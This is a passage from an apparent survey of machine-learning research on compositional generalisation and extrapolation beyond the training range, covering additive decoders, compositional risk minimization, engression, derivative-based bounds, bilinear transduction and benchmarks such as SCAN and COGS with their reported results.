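where both errors are mean squared errors. In the Waterbirds training set without waterbirds on land, ρ is about 0.90, so the factor is about 20. On the diagonal grid, the row determines the column, ρ is 1, and the bound gives no guarantee.

Dong and Ma's conditions exclude components that always vary together, component values that are new at test time, and interactions between the subsets. They called these assumptions stylised but considered their result the first to go beyond linear models and bounded density ratios.

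### Finding the components in a picture

In the grid, the learner receives a and b separately. Given a photograph, it has to find them first. In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023), Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues studied when this is possible without labels. They trained an autoencoder with an *additive decoder*, which splits each picture's code into blocks, draws a separate picture from each block, and adds these pictures pixel by pixel to reconstruct the original.

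Suppose the true pictures also arise in this way, one block per object, and the autoencoder reconstructs all the training pictures perfectly. Under several conditions, each learned block then contains the information about exactly one object, although the order of the blocks and the coordinates within them may differ from the true ones. Two conditions matter most:

- The pictures must depend on the hidden factors in a sufficiently non-linear way. If the dependence were linear, the code could mix the objects' positions in any proportions, and another additive decoder could undo the mixing.
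- The training values of the hidden factors must form a connected region. Otherwise a block could represent one object in one part of the region and a different object in another.

Once the decoder has the right blocks, it draws each object correctly for every value that occurred in training, up to constants that cancel in the sum. It can therefore draw every combination in the Cartesian product of those values.

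The researchers tested this with pictures of two balls that moved only up and down. The training set left out all pictures with both balls in the upper half, so the pairs of heights formed an L. The additive decoder could generate pictures with both balls high, but a non-additive one could not. The rank correlation between the codes and the true heights was 91.5% on the training region and 89.5% on the unseen quarter for the additive model, compared with 70.6% and 73.7% for the non-additive model. Both models reconstructed the training pictures almost perfectly, so reconstruction error alone would not have revealed the difference.

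Additive decoders fail when one object covers another, because a pixel where two balls overlap shows only the front ball, not the sum of the two. The researchers removed all pictures with such overlaps from a second experiment, in which the balls also moved sideways. The Cartesian product can also include impossible scenes, and the decoder will generate those too.

### When the way of combining is known

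Occlusion is less of a problem if we know how the objects combine. In Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, the target has the form

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)).

Each φₖ turns the properties zₖ of one component, such as its position and colour, into an intermediate picture. C then combines these pictures, for example by adding them or by letting one cover the other. The learner is given C and the properties zₖ, but has to learn the functions φₖ.

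Their theorem guarantees that if a model has the right C and fits the training distribution exactly, it also fits every recombination. Apart from technical conditions, the theorem requires that every component value occur in the training data and that the data reveal each component in full. If a circle always hides the left half of a square, the data don't determine how that half looks. The learner needs several pictures with the same square and the circle in different places, so that each pixel of the square is visible at least once. Formally, the sum of the derivatives of C with respect to that component over such pictures must be a matrix of full rank.

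Wiedemer and colleagues trained networks to draw two small shapes, or sprites, from a list of their properties. In the first two rows of the table, one sprite stayed in a base configuration while the other varied. R² measures the share of the variation the model explains, and a negative value means the model does worse than always predicting the average picture.

| Training pictures | Model | R² on seen combinations | R² on all combinations |
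|---|---|---|---|
| One sprite varies at a time | Single network | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| One sprite varies at a time | Separate networks, known C | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Same, with some positions missing | Separate networks, known C | 0.954 | 0.895 |
| The two sprites always nearly alike | Separate networks, known C | 0.867 | 0.589 |

The single network fitted the training pictures about as well as the compositional model but failed on new combinations. In the third row, the errors occurred exactly at the missing positions. In the last row, the sprites overlapped so heavily that parts of the back sprite were never visible. Not all the conditions are necessary, since a version in which each sprite also had a transparency value violated the rank condition but reached 0.979 on all combinations.

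Knowing C is a strong assumption. It is plausible for objects in a scene or instruments in a recording, but in language a model must also learn the rule of combination, as Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge.

### Adding energies instead of pixels

The models above attach one picture to each combination of components. But there are many different photographs of waterbirds on land, and a classifier has to work backwards from the photograph to the bird. Mahajan and colleagues' method, *Compositional Risk Minimization* (CRM), therefore applies the additive rule to the distribution of pictures in each cell. Let z = (z₁, …, z_m) be the attributes of a cell, such as bird type and background. An *additive energy distribution* has the form

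p(x | z) = exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − … − E_m(x, z_m)) / Z(z).

Each *energy* Eᵢ is a number that is low when picture x fits the attribute value zᵢ, and Z(z) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. A picture is likely in the cell if it fits all the attributes. The energies can be any functions of the picture, so the bird may cover the background or alter its pixels in complicated ways.

To see which cells the training data determine, we write each cell as a list of zeros and ones. The first two places stand for waterbird and landbird, and the last two for water and land. The missing cell is then a signed sum of the three seen cells:

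(1, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 1, 0).

Waterbird on land equals waterbird on water plus landbird on land minus landbird on water. The *discrete affine hull* of the seen cells is the set of all cells that we can write as a weighted sum of the seen ones, with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative.

The proof of extrapolation is short. Suppose the learned distributions match the true ones in every seen cell. Taking logarithms, the learned and true total energies in each seen cell differ only by a constant that doesn't depend on x. The total energy of a cell in the hull is the weighted sum of the total energies of seen cells, so its learned and true values also differ only by a constant. Z absorbs this constant, and the learned distribution is correct. For the waterbirds this gives

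p(x | waterbird, land) ∝ p(x | waterbird, water) · p(x | landbird, land) / p(x | landbird, water).

Mahajan and colleagues illustrate the idea with four groups of points in the plane, normally distributed around (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). If the last group is missing, we can recover its density exactly by multiplying the densities of the second and third groups and dividing by that of the first. This gives a normal distribution centred at (−1, 1) + (1, −1) − (1, 1) = (−1, −1).

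Nothing guarantees success outside the hull. For two attributes, the hull consists of the cells whose row and column are connected in the graph of seen cells. The diagonal argument applies to the other cells, with a function of the picture, α(x), in place of a number. If a cell's row and column belong to different connected groups, we can add any α(x) to the row energies of the row's group and subtract it from that group's column energies. All seen cells keep their distributions, but the total energy of the chosen cell changes by α(x). A model can therefore fit the training data perfectly and still assign that cell a completely different distribution from the true one.

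### Training the classifier in two steps

Learning p(x | z) directly would require Z(z), an integral over all possible pictures, which is usually intractable. CRM trains a classifier instead.

1. A network computes one energy for each attribute value, so four for Waterbirds. The score of a seen cell is minus the sum of its two energies, plus the logarithm of the cell's frequency in training, minus a learned bias B(z). The network learns to predict the cell of each training picture from these scores by ordinary ERM.
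2. The unseen cell has energies but no learned bias, because no training picture belongs to it. CRM computes new biases for all cells as

B*(z) = log of the average over training pictures x of exp(−E(x, z)) / Σ exp(−E(x, z̃) + log p(z̃) − B(z̃)),

where E(x, z) is the total energy and the sum runs over the seen cells z̃. The denominator plays the role of the density of x in the training data. Dividing by it turns an average over training pictures into an estimate of the integral over all pictures, so B* estimates log Z.

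At test time, CRM replaces the training frequencies with the expected test frequencies, or with equal frequencies if the test frequencies are unknown. It then adds each bird type's probabilities across the two backgrounds to get the total probability of that type. If the classifier from the first step is exact, the test frequencies are right, and all test cells lie in the hull, the final probabilities equal those of the best possible classifier.

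The theorem assumes that every picture has positive probability density in every cell. A waterbird on land is then an unseen combination of attributes, but the picture itself is still within the support of the training distribution. If its training density is tiny, the average in B* depends on very few training pictures, and small errors in the learned energies can have a large effect.

### Withholding whole groups

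Mahajan and colleagues tested CRM on six datasets. For five, they removed one group at a time from the training and validation data, left the test data unchanged, and averaged the results over all choices of group. The sixth, NICO++, has 60 classes in six contexts, and its training data already lacked 23 of the 360 groups.

They compared CRM with ERM, GroupDRO (the worst-cell method of Sagawa and colleagues), and two *logit adjustment* methods, which correct a classifier's scores for how often classes and backgrounds occur together in training. The table gives percentage accuracy in the worst group. The fourth column shows whichever logit adjustment method did better, and the last shows CRM on the original datasets.

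| Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO | Logit adjustment | CRM | CRM, original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0 | 42.3 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 39.0 | 67.8 | 57.4 | 81.8 | 89.0 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 60.5 | 63.8 | 68.2 | 73.4 | 74.7 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 7.5 | 34.3 | 55.0 | 58.7 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.9 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 67.9 | 70.0 |
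| NICO++ (objects in contexts) | 35.3 | 36.7 | 35.3 | 40.3 | 39.0 |

CRM has the highest figure on every dataset, but its lead is clear only on some. On Waterbirds and NICO++, the lead is within the variation between runs. On CelebA it is 14 points, and it grew to 28.9 points when the researchers used five attributes instead of two.

When the missing group was waterbirds on land, worst-group accuracy was 38.3 per cent with ERM, 79.3 with the better logit adjustment method and 83.7 with CRM. GroupDRO reached 67.0 per cent, although it had no pictures from the missing group to weight. It may have helped that GroupDRO gave more weight to the 184 landbirds on water, the only remaining pictures in which the background didn't match the bird. When the missing group was landbirds on water, GroupDRO fell to 11.7 per cent and CRM to 73.0.

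The second step of the algorithm accounts for much of CRM's success. With the biases from the first step, worst-group accuracy fell from 78.7 to 55.7 per cent on Waterbirds and from 58.7 to 30.4 per cent on MultiNLI.

These tests favour the method in two ways. Removing one cell from a complete grid always leaves the missing cell in the hull, so the experiments never test the boundary that the theory predicts. All the methods started from pretrained networks, whose training data may have included waterbirds on land. CRM also needs a label for every attribute, including the background, and many datasets lack these labels.

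*Compositional Risk Minimization* assumes additivity and derives generalisation. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues in the opposite direction, for classifiers trained by gradient descent on a network's representation of each picture. A valid training set contains just over half of the combinations of k yes-or-no concepts. For the classifiers to generalise from every valid training set, the representation must be a sum of one vector per concept, and the vectors for different concepts must be perpendicular.

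### When the components interact

A waterbird walking on mud leaves webbed footprints. These depend on the bird and the background together, and they appear in no picture from the other three cells. In general, an interaction adds a term w(a, b) to the target, and the additive rule cannot determine w in an unseen cell. Some interactions disappear after a change of scale. For example, if f is a product of positive terms, its logarithm is additive. Sums of several products have low rank instead and need a different rule. For other interactions, information about w has to come from elsewhere in the data.

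A learner could work out an unseen combination from similar ones it has seen. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning by Analogy*, use the example of a peacock eating rice. A learner that has never seen this may have seen a chicken eating rice, and both birds have beaks. In their model, a description such as "peacock, rice" determines high-level hidden variables, which determine lower-level ones such as the beak and the tail, which in turn determine the picture. Each hidden variable depends on a few others, its *parents*. They prove that a model that matches the true distribution on the seen combinations also matches it on a new one if, for every hidden variable, some seen combination covers the values its parents can take under the new combination. Different seen combinations can do this for different variables. In the example, chickens eating rice cover the interaction of beak and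 rice, and pictures of peacocks cover the tail.

Interactions can then take any form, but each one must have occurred somewhere in training. An elephant picking up rice with its trunk would need its own example, because no example with a beak covers it. The condition is easier to meet when each variable has few parents. Suppose a scene has ten attributes, each present or absent, and each part of the picture depends on only two of them. Six well-chosen combinations include every pair of attributes in all four states, which is enough to determine the picture for all 1,024 combinations. An additive function of ten such attributes needs eleven combinations, because the learner observes only the sum of the parts, not each part separately.

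The hidden variables must also be recoverable from pictures and descriptions. Kong and colleagues prove that this is possible under further conditions, one of which is that the picture preserves all the information in the hidden variables. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) applies a similar framework to language models, with hidden reasoning modules in place of parts of a picture.

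*Structural Extrapolated Data Generation* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) models the features of a picture as determining whether it meets a specification such as "peacock" or "eating ice cream", rather than the reverse. The training data are a selection from a larger population, and the selection excludes pictures that meet both specifications. The training data determine the full distribution of the missing pictures if the two specifications depend on separate, unrelated features, but generally do not if they share a feature, such as the beak.

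A kind of beak is likely in the missing pictures of peacocks eating ice cream if it is common among peacocks and among birds eating ice cream, relative to how common it is in the whole population. The whole population includes the excluded pictures, so this last frequency can't be estimated from the training data alone. A learner can still produce valid examples. If a kind of beak occurs in training both with peacocks and with ice cream, the learner can combine it with a peacock's other features and the ice cream, and the resulting picture has positive probability among the missing ones. This may be enough to draw one convincing picture, but a classifier or a risk estimate also needs the frequencies. Zhang and colleagues suggest a conservative approximation that treats the excluded cases as so rare that the training frequencies are nearly right for the whole population.

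Random variation in the outcome is another possible source of information. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, consider data in which only one component is active at a time, such as the responses of cells to single drugs, and predict the effect of combinations. An additive model would simply add the separate effects. Their model is

Y = Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ gₖ(βₖ · x + hₖ(ε)),

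where ε is a standard normal random variable and βₖ · x is a weighted sum of the components. The noise enters before the non-linear functions gₖ, and the second sum must always rise or always fall as ε increases.

Suppose the doses x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and Y = exp(x₁ + x₂ + ε). A sample given only the first drug at dose 1, with ε = 1, has an exponent of 2, as does a sample given both drugs at dose 1, with ε = 0. The 84th percentile of the responses to the first drug alone therefore equals the median response to both, which is e², or about 7.4. The additive rule applied to the medians would predict 2.7 + 2.7 − 1 = 4.4. If the noise were added after the exponential, the single-drug data would show the function only for exponents up to 1, and the two-function argument would apply.

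Šola and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, single-component data determine the whole distribution of Y for every combination in the Cartesian product. They fit the model by matching full distributions instead of averages, and it generalised to unseen combinations in tests on simulated data, drug screens and the tuning of machine-learning models. The neural networks they used do not enforce all the theorem's assumptions.

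The amount of data needed rises quickly with the strength of the combination. If the doses in the example went up to 3, the median response to both drugs at full dose would correspond to ε = 3 for one drug alone, and only about one sample in 740 has an ε that large.

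## What lets a regression continue beyond the training range?

A regression with a single numerical input, such as a dose, may have to make predictions above the highest value in the training data. The input has no components to recombine, and the straight line or plateau that a neural network produces by default is right only for some targets. We can still bound the function's values there, or even determine them, if its derivatives stay within the limits observed in training, if noise acts on the input before the function is applied, or if the function has low rank once we write each input as a sum.

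### Bounds from derivatives

If a function's slope stays between −1 and 1 throughout the training range, and we assume it does so everywhere, the function can change by at most δ over a distance δ past the edge. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, extend this idea to derivatives of any order q. They assume that outside the training range, the q-th derivative stays between the minimum and maximum it takes inside that range. With several inputs, this must hold separately for the derivative in each direction.

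Taylor's theorem turns the assumption into bounds. For an observed point x₀ and an unobserved point x,

f(x) = f(x₀) + f′(x₀)(x − x₀) + … + f⁽q⁾(ξ)(x − x₀)^q / q!,

where ξ is some point between the two. Only the last term can depend on what happens outside the range. For x above x₀, replacing f⁽q⁾(ξ) with its observed maximum gives an upper bound, and replacing it with the observed minimum gives a lower one. Every x₀ in the range yields valid bounds, so we can take the tightest. If the q-th derivative runs from m to M in the data, the gap between the bounds at a distance δ from the range is at most (M − m)δ^q/q!.

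One example is sin x, observed from −π to π. Its first and second derivatives both run from −1 to 1 inside and outside that interval, so the assumption holds for q = 1 and q = 2.

| Distance past π | sin x | Bounds for q = 1 | Bounds for q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.48 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.63 to −0.38 |
| 1 | −0.84 | −1 to 1 | −1.5 to −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.91 | −2 to 2 | −4 to 0 |
| 3 | −0.14 | −3 to 3 | −7.5 to 1.5 |

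The second-order bounds are narrower near the edge because they use the slope there, but they widen with the square of the distance from it. On a bounded domain, some functions that satisfy the derivative limits come arbitrarily close to each bound, so the bounds can hardly be tightened without further assumptions.

Christiansen and colleagues' limit K on the slope gave a similar guarantee, but someone had to choose K in advance. Here the limits come from the data, and they need not be symmetric. For example, if the slope is never negative in the training range, the first-order lower bound never falls below the value at the upper edge.

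The parabola x², observed from −3 to 3, violates the assumption for q = 1 because its slope runs from −6 to 6 in the data but reaches 12 at x = 6. The bounds there are −9 and 27, but the true value is 36. The upper bound is the tangent 6x − 9, which a ReLU network typically follows. We cannot tell from the data which order is safe. For q = 2 the bounds on x² are exact, because its second derivative is 2 everywhere, but x³ violates the second-order assumption, with an upper bound of 189 at x = 6 and a true value of 216.

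The two bounds coincide inside the observed range, so Pfister and Bühlmann can add them to an existing estimate without changing its predictions there. They prove that the bounds can be estimated consistently from noisy data, and use them to widen prediction intervals where observations are sparse or absent.

### Noise that reaches past the boundary

Most regression models have the form Y = g(X) + η, where the noise η shifts the output up or down. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, study the alternative

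Y = g(X + η),

which they call *pre-additive noise*. Suppose X is the prescribed dose of a drug, patients absorb up to 2 units more or less than that, and the response depends on the absorbed dose. If nobody is prescribed more than 10 units, the responses at 10 still include some to an absorbed dose of 12.

Nobody records the absorbed dose, but if g is strictly increasing, the patients with the highest responses absorbed the most. If the noise has a median of zero, the median response at dose x is g(x), and the 90th percentile is g(x + c), where c is the 90th percentile of the noise. We can find c inside the training range. If the 90th percentile at dose 5 equals the median at dose 6.5, then c = 1.5. The 90th percentile at dose 10 therefore equals the median at dose 11.5, which nobody was prescribed.

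In this example the data determine g, and so the median response, up to a dose of 12. In general the limit is the edge of the training range plus the largest possible noise, so noisier data extend it. The mean is harder to extrapolate. The data do not fully determine it at a prescribed dose of 11, because it averages g over absorbed doses of up to 13.

Shen and Meinshausen prove that if unbounded noise is added to the input before the function g is applied, the training distribution determines the distribution of Y at every x, even far outside the training range, provided that g is strictly monotone and twice differentiable. If the noise is added after g instead, the same conditions leave unlimited uncertainty outside the range, because an increasing function can rise arbitrarily steeply past the last data point. The theorem assumes unlimited data, though, and noise values large enough to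 reach far past the training range are rare.

Least-squares regression cannot exploit any of this, because it fits only the mean. *Engression* fits the whole distribution. Its network g receives x and a random number ε, and training minimises

E|Y − g(X, ε)| − ½ E|g(X, ε) − g(X, ε′)|,

where ε and ε′ are independent draws. The first term alone would make the network predict the median for every ε. The second rewards variety among its outputs. The sum is lowest when the outputs have the same distribution as Y at each x.

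In a test on air-quality data, the researchers predicted one pollutant from another after training on the lowest quarter of the input values. They used networks with three to nine layers and trained each ten times. Engression predicted well for some distance past the boundary and then diverged moderately. Least-squares networks with the same architectures fitted the training data about equally well, but their predictions scattered widely outside it, and the scatter increased with the number of layers.

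The model Y = x² + η violates the assumption of pre-additive noise because the noise is added after squaring. The spread of Y is therefore the same at every x. With pre-additive noise, Y would spread more where g is steeper, so only a linear g would give a constant spread. Shen and Meinshausen show for quadratic models that engression falls back to a linear fit in this case. The least-squares line through x² between 0 and 2 is 2x − 2/3, which gives 7.3 at x = 4, where the correct mean is 16. This error is large but bounded, unlike that of ordinary regression with a flexible function class.

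### Input noise with one active component

The model of Šola and colleagues, which predicts drug combinations from single-drug data, also relies on pre-additive noise. In its simplest version,

Y = g(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε).

If raising the first dose by 1 changes the distribution of responses exactly as adding 2 to ε would, then β₁ = 2. Data on the second drug alone determine β₂ in the same way, and the two weights then give the response to any combination. If the noise is unbounded, the data also determine the interaction terms at doses above the training range. But they determine the full model's additive term for each drug only within that drug's observed range, so the guarantee for the complete response holds only within those ranges.

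The main theorem applies only if each interaction function is a sum of exponentials multiplied by polynomials, and it excludes pure polynomials. If there are several interaction terms, the noise must also grow at a different rate in each one. In practice, the researchers used a single term in most cases.

Y = c·x₁x₂ + noise is a simple example of a function outside the model. The product x₁x₂ is zero along both axes, so the single-drug data contain no information about c. A learner that predicts 0 at (1, 1) has a squared error of c² there, apart from the noise, and this error can be arbitrarily large because c can be any number.

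The researchers tested their method, DExtrI, on two drug screens and eight neural network tuning problems. In the O'Neil screen, they trained on 11,856 measurements of single drugs on cancer cells and tested on 358,560 measurements of drug pairs. For each tuning problem, they had only 39 training observations, made by varying one of five settings at a time. The table gives the mean squared test error for both screens and two of the tuning problems.

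| Data | DExtrI | Additive network | Engression | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neil drug screen | 1.05 | 1.68 | 1.48 | 2.52 |
| ALMANAC drug screen | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Tuning, credit_g | 1.66 | 2.26 | 2.10 | 4.08 |
| Tuning, blood_transfusion | 3.38 | 3.12 | 1.83 | 2.65 |

DExtrI had the lowest average error on seven of the eight tuning problems, although it barely beat engression on one of them. Šola and colleagues attribute the result on the eighth, blood_transfusion, to an unusually flat response. A model without interactions did best on ALMANAC, which suggests that the interactions there were weak or of a different form.

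### An anchor plus a difference

A number beyond the training range can still be the sum of a number inside it and a step of a size seen in training. Netanyahu and colleagues use this fact in a method called *bilinear transduction*.

1. Write each training input x as x′ + Δ, where the *anchor* x′ is another training input and Δ is the difference between them.
2. Train two networks, f and g, with p outputs each, so that f₁(Δ)g₁(x′) + … + f_p(Δ)g_p(x′) predicts the label of x for all such pairs.
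3. For a test input x, choose a training input x′ as the anchor so that x − x′ is close to a difference that occurred in training.
4. Apply the formula from step 2 to this anchor and difference.

If the training inputs run from 0 to 5, we can write the test input 7 as 4 + 3. The anchor 4 and the difference 3 (between 1 and 4, for instance) both occur in training, but never together, so this turns an out-of-support problem into an out-of-combination problem. The largest difference in training is 5, so the method reaches at most 10, one full width of the training range past its edge. In the reported experiments, accuracy broke down at that distance.

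As with any unseen combination, the outcome depends on how the parts combine. Imagine a table with a row for each anchor, a column for each difference, and f(x′ + Δ) in each cell. Its *rank* is the smallest p for which every cell is a sum of p products, each of a row term and a column term. The exponential function has rank one, because

exp(x′ + Δ) = exp(x′) · exp(Δ).

The square has rank three, because

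(x′ + Δ)² = x′² · 1 + x′ · 2Δ + 1 · Δ².

A sine wave has rank two, and a polynomial of degree n has rank n + 1. An additive function of two components has rank at most two.

The next table shows 2^x, another rank-one function, for training inputs from 0 to 5. The cells in brackets are for inputs 6, 7 and 8.

| | Δ = −1 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x′ = 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| x′ = 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
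| x′ = 4 | 8 | 16 | (64) | (128) |
| x′ = 5 | 16 | 32 | (128) | (256) |

In a table of rank one, the rows are multiples of one another. The row for x′ = 4 starts with 8 and the row for x′ = 1 starts with 1, so the first missing cell is 8 × 8 = 64, which is indeed 2⁶. For higher ranks, we divide the table into four blocks. The missing block is then

M₂₂ = M₂₁ M₁₁⁺ M₁₂,

where M₁₁ is the top-left block and M₁₁⁺ its pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse. This works only if M₁₁ has the same rank as the whole table.

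Choosing p too small gives wrong answers. Applied to x² with the cells for 1 + 0, 1 + 2 and 4 + 0, the rank-one rule predicts 9 × 16 / 1 = 144 at x = 6 instead of 36. We can detect this mistake from the training data, because no rank-one table fits all the seen squares. A p that is too large can go undetected. For 2^x with p = 2, we can add any number to a single missing cell, and the table will still match all the seen cells and have rank at most two.

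### The guarantee and its constants

Netanyahu and colleagues prove an error bound under three assumptions:

- The training pairs cover three of the four blocks, and the test pairs fall within the four blocks together. In both cases the density ratio is at most κ.
- The target is a sum of p products, f*(Δ) · g*(x′), and its mean square in each block is at most M².
- Within the top-left block, f* and g* vary in all p directions. Let σ² be the mean square of f* in its weakest direction times that of g* in its weakest direction. Then σ² must be positive.

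If the training risk is at most σ²/(4κ), the test risk under squared loss satisfies

R_test ≤ κ² (1 + 64 M⁴/σ⁴) · R_train.

So a perfect fit extrapolates perfectly, but the constant is large. Since the training pairs have to cover three blocks at once, κ is at least 3. M² is also at least pσ², so the constant is at least 585 for a function of rank one and 5,193 for rank three. Actual errors may be far smaller than this worst case.

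In tests with one input, the researchers trained the method on inputs from 20 to 40 and tested it on 10 to 20 and 40 to 50. It accurately continued periodic functions, a sawtooth, and a repeating pattern that grew with each repetition. It did poorly on a polynomial of degree 8 when trained between −1 and 1 and tested out to ±1.6. That polynomial has rank nine, so the theorem could apply in principle, but there may be so little variation along the weakest of the nine directions that the bound is useless.

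They also predicted where to grasp mugs, bottles and teapots at unseen angles, positions and sizes, and trained simulated robots by imitation. For reaching and pushing, the training goals lay in one half of the workspace and the test goals in the other. The table gives average errors on the test cases, where the error for the robots is how far the final state was from the goal.

| Task | Linear model | Ordinary network | Anchors, no bilinear form | Bilinear transduction |
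|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping, all objects | 0.143 | 0.118 | 0.112 | 0.018 |
| Reaching | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Pushing | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.020 |
| Striking a ball of unseen mass | 0.609 | 0.469 | 0.495 | 0.149 |
| Carrying a ball with a robot hand | 0.337 | 0.331 | 0.409 | 0.147 |

The fourth column shows that anchors alone help little. A linear model does just as well on reaching because that task is nearly linear, but the bilinear form does clearly better on the other tasks.

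The grasping result depended on extra information, because the researchers paired mugs only with mugs and bottles only with bottles during training. In a separate comparison, pairing all objects freely raised the error from 0.027 to 0.068, although a learned rule for choosing the pairs brought it down to 0.024. The method also needs inputs that we can meaningfully subtract, so the researchers first reduced each object's point cloud to twelve numbers. But the ordinary network did better at striking the ball when the researchers first passed the inputs through periodic functions, with an error of 0.151 against the method's 0.256.

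### When the rank is only approximately low

Any table is a sum of rank-one tables of decreasing size. In measured data, these sizes usually shrink gradually instead of dropping to zero, so the data rarely have an exact low rank. *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang, 2023) allows the i-th size to shrink as slowly as 1/i^(1+γ), for some γ > 0. The learner keeps r of the rank-one tables and ignores the rest.

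A larger r ignores fewer pieces, but the smallest pieces it includes are harder to estimate, and errors in them can grow in the missing block. For ordinary ERM, the part of the bound that comes from the ignored pieces is proportional to r^(6−2γ), so doubling r divides it by four when γ = 4 but multiplies it by four when γ = 2. The guarantee requires γ > 3 so that this part shrinks as r grows. It also requires that none of the learned pieces be too small, which the researchers could not ensure for ERM in general. They therefore designed a two-stage version of ERM whose test error tends to zero for every γ > 0 as the data grow.

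Earlier results required an abrupt drop in size between the pieces the learner keeps and those it ignores. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a result about matrices in which the relative drop matters instead. If the sizes are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the tenth and eleventh differ by only about 0.0005, but the eleventh is half the tenth, which is a large relative drop.

The condition that remains from the exact case is that every feature of the target that matters in the missing block must also appear in the top-left block. A function that is 0 up to x = 5 and then rises with slope 1 violates this. If the training inputs run from 0 to 5, every seen cell is 0, and the natural completion predicts 0 at x = 10 instead of 5. The derivative bounds also fail on this function, since they are 0 everywhere.

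### From inputs to whole tasks

*Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) applies the same idea to functions instead of inputs. Suppose a model has seen the trajectories of cannonballs fired at speeds from 30 to 60 and has to predict the trajectory at 65. The paper's *Relational Task Extrapolator* (RTE) takes the trajectory at 60 as its anchor and applies a change of +5, which it has learned from pairs of training trajectories.

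The model usually receives only a few points on the new curve, without the speed. RTE converts those points into a list of numbers that describes the task, finds the training task with the most similar list, and uses the difference between the two lists as the change. When tasks differ in discrete ways, RTE tries combinations of known tasks and changes and keeps the one that best fits the given points. The error bound is Netanyahu and colleagues' bound multiplied by a factor that depends on how fast the functions change from task to task.

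In one experiment, the training tasks were quadratics with leading coefficients from 0.5 to 2.5, and the test tasks had coefficients from 2.5 to 3.5. The mean squared error was 733 for RTE and about 120,000 for an ordinary network. The gain was smaller for cubics, where the errors were 1.53 and 2.86. In tests on degree 9 polynomials after training on lower degrees, the error fell from 0.58 to 0.37 with RTE. It fell to 0.05 when the researchers supplied the correct anchor and new coefficient, so much of the remaining error came from choosing these incorrectly.

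They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small language model, to predict the output of two string operations applied one after the other, such as sorting the letters and then shifting them. The model had seen each operation but not the tested pairs. It was right 19.8 per cent of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 30.2 per cent with written reasoning and a vote among 16 answers, and 45.3 per cent with RTE. When given the correct two operations, it reached 76.0 per cent. RTE's training requires labels that show how the tasks are related, but the model still reached 41.7 per cent with only a quarter of these labels.

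When a distant task requires a larger change than any between two training tasks, RTE can divide the change into steps of a size seen in training and use each predicted curve as the anchor for the next step. The intermediate curves have no data, so RTE interpolates between the known points of the first anchor and those of the target. The table shows mean squared errors for tasks three and four steps away.

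| Function family | Network, 3 steps away | RTE, 3 steps | Network, 4 steps away | RTE, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 452,000 | 163,000 | 1,090,000 | 494,000 |
| Cubic | 25.7 | 4.8 | 108.6 | 32.3 |
| Exponential | 85.5 | 35.5 | 463.8 | 391.2 |
| Line plus triangle wave | 9.7 | 2.1 | 29.2 | 7.3 |
| Line plus sine wave | 10.3 | 5.8 | 21.4 | 14.9 |

RTE has the lower error in every row, but its errors accumulate. For cubics they grow from 1.5 after one step to 4.8 after three and 32.3 after four, although part of this growth may reflect steeper curves. For exponentials, most of RTE's advantage is gone by the fourth step. Small steps also help only if they can reach the target function. If the training tasks are all quadratics, no sequence of changes in their coefficients produces a sine wave.

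## Do neural networks learn compositional structure from data?

Several of the methods described so far extrapolate because a designer built in the right way of combining parts, such as adding pictures or multiplying an anchor term by a difference term. Most networks in practical use have no such rule built in, but they may still combine parts correctly if ordinary training favours that solution over the others that fit the same data. Researchers have tested this since 2018, first with small artificial languages and later with pictures, programs and written reasoning.

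### Commands, sentences and queries

Three language tests shaped this line of work. In each, the test items use the words and rules of the training items in new combinations.

| Test | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN (2018) | jump twice and turn left | JUMP JUMP LTURN |
| CFQ (2020) | Who directed Elysium? | A database query for every person who directed that film |
| COGS (2020) | A hedgehog ate the cake | hedgehog(x₁), cake(x₄), eat.agent(x₂, x₁), eat.theme(x₂, x₄) |

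Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni created SCAN and found that networks with high training accuracy failed badly on new combinations, according to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026). On COGS, transformers interpreted 96 to 99 per cent of sentences correctly when the combinations were familiar, but only 16 to 35 per cent when they were new. The combinations in CFQ's training and test sets are as different as possible, while single elements are about equally common in both. According to *CompoST* (2025), transformers did well on its familiar combinations, but their accuracy fell sharply on new ones.

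COGS tests two kinds of generalisation, as the survey *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) explains. Its lexical items put a familiar word into a familiar structure in which that word did not appear during training. For example, a noun seen only as a subject in training appears as an object. Its structural items use sentence structures that are absent from the training data.

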